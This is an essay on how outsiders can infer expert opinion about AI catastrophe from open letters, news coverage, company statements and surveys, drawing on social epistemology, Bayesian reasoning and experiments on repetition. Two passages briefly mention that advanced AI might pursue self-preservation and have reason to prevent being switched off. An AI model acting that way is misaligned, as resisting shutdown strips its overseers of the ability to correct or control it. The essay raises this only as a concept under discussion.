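# How people infer expert consensus on AI risk from open letters, company statements, news coverage and museums

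## What does it mean to infer expert consensus from public signals?

Few people can judge for themselves whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so most rely on public signals, the visible evidence from which outsiders infer what experts believe. These signals include open letters, statements by the heads of AI companies, news articles and occasionally museum exhibits. The worry is usually about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of it concerns superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

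In March 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, published a post called *The Overton Window widens*. The writer sometimes talked to people who were nervous about saying in public that AI might overpower humanity, because the belief might sound too weird, so the post listed news outlets and prominent people that had already discussed the danger. The New York Times, CNBC and TIME had run articles about it. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had spoken about it, as had the leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

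Lichtenberg (2026) drew a similar inference from audience size in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, a September 2026 article in the business magazine *Fortune*. Jacob Coxon's post about his recent resignation from the AI company Anthropic had 100 million views, and Lichtenberg took this as a sign that the Overton window was "more open than ever" to talk of an AI apocalypse.

Joseph Overton, a senior vice president at a Michigan think tank, came up with the Overton window in the mid-1990s. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how a think tank with no votes can still influence policy. He ordered the possible policies on an issue from least to most government interference. The window is the range of those policies that politicians can support without risking a backlash from voters. The phrase is now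 used more broadly, and in discussions of AI it has come to mean the range of opinions that people can voice in public without ridicule or loss of standing.

That definition doesn't refer to experts or evidence. The Mackinac Center acknowledges that falsehoods and honest mistakes can shift the window. Its example is the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which contributed to support for the war.

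### Four things a signal may show

When a worry about AI turns up in a newspaper or on a famous person's lips, an outsider might conclude any of the following:

1. Many people have heard of the idea.
2. People can voice it without ridicule.
3. Many experts hold it.
4. It is true.

The American argument over climate change shows that public debate can be a poor guide to expert opinion. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), describes how Fox News and the Wall Street Journal campaigned against the scientific view of global warming, and reports a 2010 Gallup poll in which 48% of the public said claims about its seriousness were exaggerated. Doubt about warming was well known and respectable, yet 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant contributor.

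Agreement among experts is often the best evidence an outsider can get for a claim, but experts have sometimes agreed on claims that turned out to be false. Whether the experts who worry about AI are right is a separate question from what they believe and how an outsider can find that out.

The 2023 post claimed only that people could talk about the danger openly, and added that reputational worries remained and that some of the messaging was poor. The evidence, roughly an hour of searching plus suggestions from friends on Facebook and Slack, was about right for such a limited claim. But an hour spent looking for articles that take a danger seriously will turn up some regardless of what most experts think, and nobody counted the articles that dismissed the danger.

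Gates, Musk and Hawking were famous but were not AI researchers, though a reader skimming the list could easily take it for a list of experts. Gates was not even very alarmed, since he thought runaway AI was possible but "no more urgent today" than a few months earlier. Altman mentioned in one statement that some people in the AI field think the risks are "fictitious", so the list included evidence that experts disagreed. The most direct evidence of expert opinion was a New York Times column by Ezra Klein that cited a 2022 survey of AI experts. An NBC item compared AI to an airplane that half its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. That comparison seems to draw on the same survey, so a reader who counts both items has probably counted one finding twice.

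Some readers inferred "experts think this" from "people can say this". One commenter wrote of the chance that AI destroys humanity, "I'm pretty sure that no expert puts it below 1%." But Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, believes the probability is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Another reader posted a GPT-4 summary that described people "talking openly" as "growing awareness and acceptance".

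Press coverage of a worry is some evidence that experts support it, because newspapers would probably give it less room if every expert dismissed it. The evidence is weak, though, since newspapers gave plenty of room to a view about climate change that hardly any climatologist held.

### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Expert consensus means that a large majority of a particular group of experts agrees on a particular claim. Both the group and the claim need to be stated, because with AI risk, changing either can change whether a consensus exists.

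Field surveyed 111 people who work in AI or study it. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. A journalist could use these answers to report that experts are worried or that they are split, without misreporting a number.

At least four groups could be called experts on AI risk. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Among Field's respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Safety researchers know these arguments, but they are self-selected, since people who think the danger is nonsense seldom make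 a career of it. Those in Field's sample also knew less than their colleagues about some of the harder parts of ordinary machine learning. Forecasters are practised at prediction but often have no special knowledge of AI. Company staff can see systems that nobody outside has seen, but they are paid by firms that sell AI.

In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The size of that gap deserves little weight, because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and the safety researchers numbered about ten, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. But the direction is what one would expect, and it means that the choice of which group to ask strongly affects the result.

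In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes objective experts, who have many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, from reputational experts, whom people widely believe to be experts, rightly or not. Public signals identify reputational experts, since newspapers quote people who have the reputation. To identify objective experts, an outsider would need to know who holds true beliefs about AI catastrophe, which is what is in dispute. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", for someone who knows the existing evidence and the views of the leading people in the field, whether or not their own conclusions are correct. On AI risk, this weaker kind of expertise may be the most anyone can check.

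### Goldman's tests

Laypeople struggle to weigh the arguments about AI risk themselves because, according to Goldman, much of any expert's argument consists of what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot check. For example, a newspaper reader can quickly understand the idea of instrumental convergence but cannot tell whether real systems will behave that way. Appealing to one's own values won't help much either. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed arguments that leading proponents and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that the two sides differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts rather than in their morals. So laypeople, in Anderson's phrase, "mostly judge what to believe by judging whom to believe". A commenter in *Widening Overton Window*, a forum thread that followed the 2023 post, wrote that most people were looking for "serious-seeming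 people" to tell them whether AI was a threat.

Goldman asks how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another when the two contradict each other, and lists five possible sources of evidence.

Someone who can't judge the content of a debate can still notice that one side answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them. Anyone can try this with AI by listening to experts on podcasts. Goldman himself calls it a delicate matter, because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than a good researcher.

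**How many other experts agree.** Suppose one expert, X, believes a claim H, and a second expert, Y, agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if

$$P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false}).$$

If Y is a disciple who copies everything X believes, the probability that Y agrees with X about a hypothesis H is 1 whether H is true or false, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases. To add evidence, Y must have some chance of catching X's mistakes, for example by running separate experiments or testing X's reasons before accepting them. A small group of independent thinkers can therefore outweigh a large group of followers, and Goldman would not side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists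 were more numerous. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the general principle behind this is false and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption.

The test is hard to apply to AI because outsiders rarely know who persuaded whom. It is also meant for judging whether a view is true, so someone who only wants to know how many experts hold the view should count the disciple too.

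Degrees, positions and prizes are visible signs of what other experts think of these two experts, and they take a few minutes to look up.

Experts' interests can bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An outsider can easily find out who employs an AI expert, but it is harder to work out which way the bias runs. A company has reasons to play down a danger and perhaps also to advertise how powerful its product is, while a safety researcher's funding may depend on other people's alarm. Goldman points out that a whole research community can share such a bias, and then asking more of its members won't help.

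Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. In 2000, almost nobody could work out whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something about the subject.

AI researchers have made no checkable predictions about extinction, but they have made many about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them specialists in the risks under discussion and the rest superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at short-range prediction. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and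 superforecasters 2.3%. On the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled, participants' accuracy did not correlate with their views on long-term risks.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about the pace. Judging sources by their track record can therefore give a different result from judging them by their financial interests, since company leaders had the clearest financial interest but were only slightly wrong. A good record of forecasting how fast AI improves is also at best indirect evidence of skill at predicting whether it will end in catastrophe.

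### Anderson's tests

Goldman considers a novice who has to choose between two people, while Anderson considers a citizen who wants to know whether the trustworthy experts as a body agree. The citizen's question is much closer to what readers of open letters want to know. Anderson also sets a realistic limit on effort by assuming the citizen has a high-school education, does a simple web search and looks at only the first few results.

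She begins with a ladder of expertise that rises from laypeople to people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, and so on up to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field, who can be recognised by signs such as major prizes. The weight of a person's word rises steeply near the top. Applying the ladder to the 2023 list helps by excluding Musk, Gates and Hawking, but it can't settle the disagreement among the leading researchers who remain. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), both warn that AI could endanger civilisation. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, disagrees. The ladder also assumes agreement on which field is relevant, and people dispute whether that is machine learning or AI safety.

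The next criteria are honesty and responsibility. Conflicts of interest, faked data, cherry-picked statistics and misrepresentation of opponents all count against a witness, as do avoiding peer review and repeating a refuted claim without ever answering the refutation. Anderson's example of the last fault is a denier of evolution who says there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist list half a dozen ancestors of the whale, and then repeats the claim. A listener can notice this without knowing anything about whales. The same check works for claims about AI. If someone says that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and a critic replies that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent this, a listener can at least notice whether the first speaker answers.

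Finally, Anderson names three places to look for a consensus: reviews of the peer-reviewed literature, surveys of trustworthy experts, and consensus reports by leaders of the field. On climate change, all three agreed, and a reader could find them through Wikipedia. On AI, these sources are patchier. Most machine-learning papers are about making systems work and take no position on extinction, so a count of the literature would reveal little about expert opinion on that risk. Surveys exist, and an ordinary reader can ask, as Anderson does of any survey, whether the sample was representative and the questions neutral.

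Consensus reports have begun to appear. In July 2026 a panel of 40 scientists and experts from every region published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), under a mandate to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. This is close to the document Anderson asks for, and anyone can read its summary in ten minutes. The panel's members affirm that they broadly agree with the findings, though not with every point. But because the warning is only that the gap "may" lead to catastrophe, someone who thinks the danger remote could sign it alongside someone who thinks it likely.

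Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus exists. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 philosophy paper, takes the more pessimistic view that assessing rival experts will not reliably leave a layperson with a better justified opinion. Both positions concern whether to believe what the experts claim. A person can suspend judgment about whether AI will cause a catastrophe and still learn from a decent survey how many researchers think it might.

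## When is a public signal evidence of what experts believe?

A public signal is evidence that experts agree if it would be more likely to appear when they agree than when they don't. The likelihood ratio measures this: how much more probable the signal is if the experts agree than if they do not. Bayes' rule, the basic rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

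$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(\text{not } A \mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid \text{not } A)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. Here A is the claim that the experts agree and S is the signal. Someone who starts out thinking agreement unlikely, with odds of 1 to 4, and then sees a signal with a likelihood ratio of 8 should end up with odds of 2 to 1 in favour. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, even if the signal made every front page.

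### A letter with 350 names

Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers, and 350 of them sign a letter warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Even if everyone who signed agrees with the letter, the number of signatures alone doesn't show how many of the other 19,650 agree too.

| Share of the field that agrees | Number who agree | Share of those who must have signed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 17.5% |
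| 30% | 6,000 | 5.8% |
| 60% | 12,000 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 18,000 | 1.9% |

Every signing rate in the last column is plausible. Many people who agree with a letter never hear of it, dislike one sentence in it, or don't sign letters, so a rate of 3% would not be surprising. A rate of 17.5% is also plausible if the worried researchers know one another and share the link. A reader might think the letter is 1.5 times as likely if 60% of the field agrees with it as if 10% does. If that reader started with even odds between the two, they should move to odds of 3 to 2 in favor of 60%, which is a small change for a letter with 350 names.

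The same field could also produce an equally long letter on the other side. If 60% of its 20,000 researchers agree with the warning, 8,000 don't, and fewer than 5% of those would need to sign the opposing letter.

The number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. The 20,000 is only an upper limit on that number, because nobody knows how many researchers saw the letter. Suppose instead that the organisers had emailed 500 researchers picked at random and 350 had signed. If only 10% of the field agreed, about 50 of those 500 would agree, and 350 signatures would be almost impossible unless people were signing things they didn't believe. The same number of names would then give an enormous likelihood ratio.

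### Counting sources that are not independent

Readers usually see several signals. Someone who has read ten articles about worried AI experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, might multiply the ratios and get 58. That would be correct if the articles were independent, meaning that each reporter had separately found out what experts think. If all ten reporters rewrote one press release, the combined ratio is still 1.5.

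Most cases fall between these two, and there is a formula for them. Treat each source as a rough estimate of the share of experts who are worried. Say that there are n sources, that their errors all have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{v\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}{n}.$$

With independent sources it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as informative:

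$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten sources with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.1 is enough to cut ten sources to about five. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) found that one more correlated expert usually adds very little, a result they described as surprising. Averaging gets rid of the mistakes that each source makes on its own, but any mistake that all of them share stays in the average.

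*Bridging Dependence* (2026) contains a model in which each member of a group copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise decides alone. If the leader and followers are equally reliable, the correlation ρ between any two members is π². A correlation of 0.5 therefore requires each member to copy the leader about 71% of the time.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence when experts' judgments are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their judgments were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5 in the simulation's underlying variables, all 14 were wrong together about 1.5% of the time.

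The effective number is a good guide to how far an average can be trusted, but a poor guide to how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a crowd whose members all copy one common source with some probability and otherwise judge independently. If that probability is 0.5 and each person is right 70% of the time, the majority of a very large crowd is right about 85% of the time, because it is right 70% of the time when members copy and nearly always when they don't. The effective number for this crowd is about two, but two independent people who toss a coin when they disagree would be right only 70% of the time.

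### Information cascades

Sources can become dependent even when everyone behaves sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen through an information cascade, in which successive people follow those before them and ignore their own evidence.

In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Suppose they are choosing whether to endorse or reject a claim that has an even chance of being true. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence those people had. Anyone whose information favors neither choice tosses a coin.

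1. The first person goes by their own evidence, so everybody else can work out what that evidence was.
2. The second person does the same if their evidence matches the first person's choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both endorsed the claim. The third person knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did. If the third person's own evidence is unfavourable, it cancels the first person's, but the second person's choice still tips the balance. The claim now has about a 57% chance of being true, so the third person endorses it against their own evidence.
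4. The fourth person realises that the third would have endorsed the claim either way, and so learns nothing from that choice. This leaves the fourth person in exactly the third person's position, and the same goes for everyone after.

If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel and the third person starts afresh.

Suppose the claim is true. After two people, there is a 59.5% chance that a cascade has started in the right direction, a 19.5% chance that one has started in the wrong direction, and a 21% chance that none has started. If none has started, the process repeats with the next two people. In the long run, the crowd settles on the right answer about 75% of the time, which is hardly better than the 70% for one person acting alone. If 21 people had shared their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been right about 97% of the time.

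An outsider can easily misread a cascade. The people in it all think the claim is more likely true than not, but some are 88% sure and others only 57% sure, and their actions don't show which. A thousand endorsements look like a thousand independent judgments when perhaps only the first two carried any information. This also makes cascades fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a small amount of new public information can make the whole crowd switch.

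The model fits signatures better than it fits research papers. People who can see each other's evidence as well as their choices will eventually correct an early mistake, because enough contrary evidence outweighs the early choices. The arguments about AI catastrophe are public, which should make such mistakes easier to correct. But an AI researcher who sees two famous colleagues sign a warning can't see how carefully they examined it first.

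### Cheap talk and costly signals

Some signals are weak because anyone can send them and lose nothing if they are false. Such signals are called cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, when the receiver's decision affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender reports only which part of the range of possibilities contains the truth.

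An invented example shows why. Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public considers every value equally likely. The company wants the public to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. It can't credibly announce an exact number, because the public would expect it to understate the danger and would correct for that, so the company would understate it further. But it can credibly say "low" for anything up to 70 and "high" for anything above. People who hear "low" will guess 35, the middle of that range, and people who hear "high" will guess 85. If the truth is 75, the company wants the public to think 65, which is nearer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully reports "high". If the truth is 65, it wants the public to think 55, which is nearer to 35, so it truthfully reports "low".

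The sender can convey more when its interests are closer to the listener's. In this example, a company that wanted the public's estimate to be 25 or more points below the truth could convey nothing. The model also assumes that the listener knows the direction and size of the sender's bias. Outsiders can't be sure of either for AI companies, so the companies' statements are harder to interpret than the model suggests.

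A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which was about education. In a simple version, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful, but each unit costs the better workers 0.5 and the others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The better workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they get the education. The others would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't. If employers required only half a unit, all the workers would get it, and employers still couldn't tell them apart.

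An act is evidence of a belief if someone who doesn't hold the belief would lose more by doing it than someone who does. A large loss alone doesn't guarantee this. An AI researcher who gives up a large salary to warn about the technology would be making a strange choice if they thought the warning was nonsense. If they already had a better job lined up, their resignation is much weaker evidence. Judging what AI companies have given up requires evidence about particular cases.

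Fewer people also speak publicly when doing so is risky. If a researcher could lose a grant for signing a letter, the 350 signatures are better evidence of what the signers believe, but a worse guide to how many others agree.

### When experts hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view. It can make public signals understate a belief as well as overstate it. The people in the 2023 LessWrong post who were nervous about saying that AI might overpower humanity were at least keeping quiet, which affects a count of signatures in the same way as a false denial.

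Kuran explained sudden revolutions by supposing that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before that person will. For example, ten researchers might all be privately worried about AI. The first will speak whatever happens, the second once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten speak. If the second researcher instead waits for two others, only the first speaks, although the researchers' opinions about AI are the same in both cases. A sudden rush of experts expressing worry may therefore mean that speaking has become safer and that few of them have changed their minds. In a cascade, by contrast, people change their beliefs because they learn from what others did.

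Experts can also pretend to agree. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists seemed divided, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty. Soviet biologists faced much cruder pressure to agree, since those who rejected Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked the Gulag.

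The views that AI researchers feel pressure to hide may depend on where they work. Someone who doubts AI risk at a safety organisation has a reason to stay quiet, as does someone who worries about it in a university department where colleagues find the topic silly. Public statements from either place are therefore an imperfect measure of what people there think. Anonymous surveys remove most of the reason to stay quiet, which is a large advantage over signed letters.

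### Does a copied opinion count?

A disciple who copies a teacher's view still counts as someone who holds it. Philosophers dispute whether the disciple's opinion gives any extra reason to think the view is true.

Thomas Kelly, like Goldman, argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation almost all accepted a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, truths of meaning and truths of fact), while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident, and Kelly thinks Cohen should sharply discount the numbers on both sides. A pupil with a good teacher may do better by believing whatever the teacher believes, but once an outsider has counted the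 teacher's opinion, the pupil's adds no further evidence.

The same discount would apply to safety researchers who learned their views at the same few programmes and to machine-learning researchers who learned their scepticism from the same few supervisors.

Jennifer Lackey disagrees, arguing that we don't need a general rule that dependent opinions add nothing. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates Lackey's 2013 argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite, and Chad copies Beth. All three are equally good at logic. If Chad checked Beth's working before copying, his agreement surely adds something, since nobody checked Anna's answer. If he only checked that Beth was reliable, his agreement still adds new evidence about her. If he copied blindly, he isn't behaving rationally, so he doesn't count as Beth's intellectual equal.

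Barnett accepts her verdicts about checking but defends the rule. The counterexample involves people who guess the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by head movements, while millions of others judge by strut. Each method is right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies one. Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male. The chicken is still equally likely to be either sex, because everyone who uses the strut method was bound to give the same answer. The millions are all rational, though, and they may never have met.

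So Barnett proposes asking how predictable the agreement was beforehand, a test that doesn't depend on who influenced whom. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six, which makes Beth's answer 83% likely to be correct. If Chad always copies her, his agreement leaves that figure at 83%. If he works independently and agrees, it rises to 96%. If he checks her answer before copying it, with a 50% chance of catching any mistake and no chance of spoiling a right answer, his agreement raises it to 91%.

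Agreement between people who tend to disagree can be even stronger evidence than agreement between people who judge independently. In the extreme case, where Beth and Chad never make the same mistake, any answer they share must be right. An outsider would learn more if Yann LeCun signed a warning alongside Geoffrey Hinton than if another of Hinton's usual allies did, because hardly anyone would expect LeCun to sign.

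Barnett's approach seems to settle most of the dispute, because Lackey's cases of checking are exactly the ones where agreement wasn't certain in advance. The test also works on public signals. A reader who has seen one article about an open letter could have predicted that other papers would cover it, so the later articles add little evidence beyond the first.

### When a consensus indicates knowledge

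Boaz Miller argues that a consensus is a good reason to believe something when shared knowledge is the best explanation of why the group agrees. The agreement could also come from luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front, and Miller proposes three conditions that together make those explanations unlikely.

Social calibration requires the members to mean the same thing by their words and to use the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of a failure is the consensus document from a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo. On one account, countries could agree on it because terms such as "family planning" were open to several readings. "Catastrophe" and "loss of control" may well allow the same kind of agreement in statements about AI.

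The second condition, apparent consilience of evidence, requires that different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way and that nobody ignores or suppresses evidence that doesn't. This is harder to meet for AI catastrophe than for climate change because no one can observe an AI catastrophe.

The third condition, social diversity, guards against biases that may not be visible in the evidence itself. Miller imagines several kinds of study all finding that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. The finding looks solid until we learn that tobacco companies helped fund every study.

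Diversity isn't foolproof, because different biases can push in the same direction. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Drug companies also stood to earn more from years of antacid sales than from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

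Miller doesn't require unanimity. If each of 100 experts has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 do is about 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. We should therefore expect a few dissenters even when the evidence is very good.

Miller also treats consensus as something a group accepts together. Its members agree to let a claim stand as the group's position, even if some of them don't believe it. So we can't assume that all forty people named on the United Nations panel's report believe every claim in it.

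### Questions to put to any signal

- **Who could have spoken?** For a letter, this means finding out how many people the organisers approached. For a news article, it means asking how many experts the reporter rang and how many of them the article left out.
- **What did it cost?** The useful comparison is between what it cost this person and what it would have cost someone who didn't believe it. It is also worth asking what speaking would have cost the people who stayed silent.
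- **Who copied whom?** Dates help here, as several articles from the same week often go back to one event. So does checking whether the signatories share an employer, a funder or a teacher.
- **What exactly was endorsed?** A quick check is to write out the sentence people signed and ask who would have refused. A "may" or a "could" rules out very few people.

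## How do people judge from public signals what experts think?

Checking whether sources copied each other takes effort, and psychologists have tested whether people do it. Readers often treat repetition as a sign of agreement even when they know it comes from one source. They judge agreement better when the sources clearly worked separately.

### One person speaking three times

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments from an invented focus group of five New Jersey homeowners about whether the state should preserve open land. Some students read one comment in favour, by Jim. Others read three, either all by Jim or by three different people. The students then estimated how many New Jersey homeowners supported the idea.

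| What the students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One comment by one person | 57% |
| Three comments by the same person | 66% |
| Three comments by three people | 72% |

Jim's two extra comments contained no information about anyone else's opinion, but they raised the estimate by nine points. Across their experiments, Weaver and colleagues estimated that one person speaking three times had 90% as much influence as three people speaking once each. That figure compares the final ratings, which were already fairly high after a single comment. Counting only the increase after the first comment, Jim's repetition had about 60% of the effect of two more supporters.

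The students might have reasoned that Jim would keep repeating himself only if the others agreed. To rule this out, the researchers showed 305 students an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian political party. Some saw the same email three times on the page, as if the software had malfunctioned. They estimated support for its view within the party at 44%, compared with 38% among those who saw the email once. The difference remained among students who knew they had read three copies of one message. Weaver and colleagues think the cause is familiarity. An opinion comes to mind more easily after several readings, and people mistake that ease for a memory of having heard it from many others.

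Knowing a group's real opinion helps people discount repetition, but perhaps not for long. Among 110 Harvard students, repetition raised estimates for a Belgian party from 43% to 63%, but not for the US Republican Party, whose position on abortion they already knew. Princeton students, whose campus was known to oppose professional schools, also ignored one student's repeated arguments for such schools if they answered straight away. But after five minutes reading an unrelated article, those who had seen the repeated arguments rated student support at 4.37 out of 7, compared with 3.55 among those who had seen only one. So someone who has read a survey of AI researchers may correctly discount a much-quoted expert that day, but do so less well once the quotation feels familiar and they no longer clearly remember its source.

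The miscounting can be small when people are trying to count. In *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall*, Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles (2022) showed participants comments about a photograph of a dress that looks blue and black to some viewers and white and gold to others, and paid them according to how accurately they estimated the number of people on each side. When one person's comment appeared six times, participants overcounted by about one message on average. They made smaller errors if they disagreed with that person, or if they knew in advance what the question would be. Newspaper readers rarely keep count of experts, so their errors may be larger.

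### Several articles quoting one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested something closer to ordinary news reading by giving 240 American adults made-up articles about Japan's economy. One group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

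People who read four different experts were 15 points more confident than the group that read only two articles, and people who read one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident. The two-point gap could easily be chance. The result was the same among participants who later identified every source correctly, so overlooking the names doesn't explain it.

The researchers got similar results when they used student essays about a Swedish tax policy, and when they asked people to recall the sources before rating the claim. They also asked a new group of 240 people in advance whether articles that cite different sources are more believable than articles that all cite the same one. Half said yes, a third saw no difference, and 16% thought a shared source was more believable. Even among the half who preferred different sources, one expert cited four times raised confidence by 14 points,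 while four experts raised it by 20. The researchers treat this 6-point gap as no difference, but only about 40 of these people were in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest tendency to give a repeated source less weight.

People were much better at discounting repetition when the articles reported that students had seen a bear on a school campus. Several witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one witness quoted in several articles raised it by only 4. It's much easier to see that a second report adds nothing when it repeats a sighting than when it repeats an economic forecast. Predictions that AI will cause a catastrophe are much more like economic forecasts than bear sightings, so readers will probably discount repetition less than they should.

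### When readers do notice

One explanation for the failure is that people don't expect economists to be independent. If four economists all looked at the same data, a reader has little reason to find them more convincing than one. The psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues tested this idea at UNSW, an Australian university, according to the university's article *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus* (2022). They repeated the earlier experiment but told some participants that the sources had used different data and methods. Those participants found several sources more convincing than one repeated source.

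The team then showed 200 people tweets about a fictional election, most of which predicted the same winner. The tweets predicting that winner either each cited a different polling company or all cited the same one. People found the prediction more convincing when the companies differed, and a further 365 participants responded the same way. But people still gave the repeated poll some extra weight.

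Polls are an unusually clear case, since most people know that two polls are better than one. In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) used twelve varied claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. Their 111 participants read four tweets that agreed and that shared either four different news reports or a single one. Participants moved towards the tweets' position by the same amount either way. They cared whether the sources differed only when the tweets made clear that their writers had based their opinions on the source. A typical post sharing an article about AI danger doesn't make this clear.

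Averages also hide large differences between people. In Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, each participant judged 60 claims, enough to analyze each person separately. About a third responded to whether the sources were independent, and a quarter of that group found a shared source more convincing than several separate ones.

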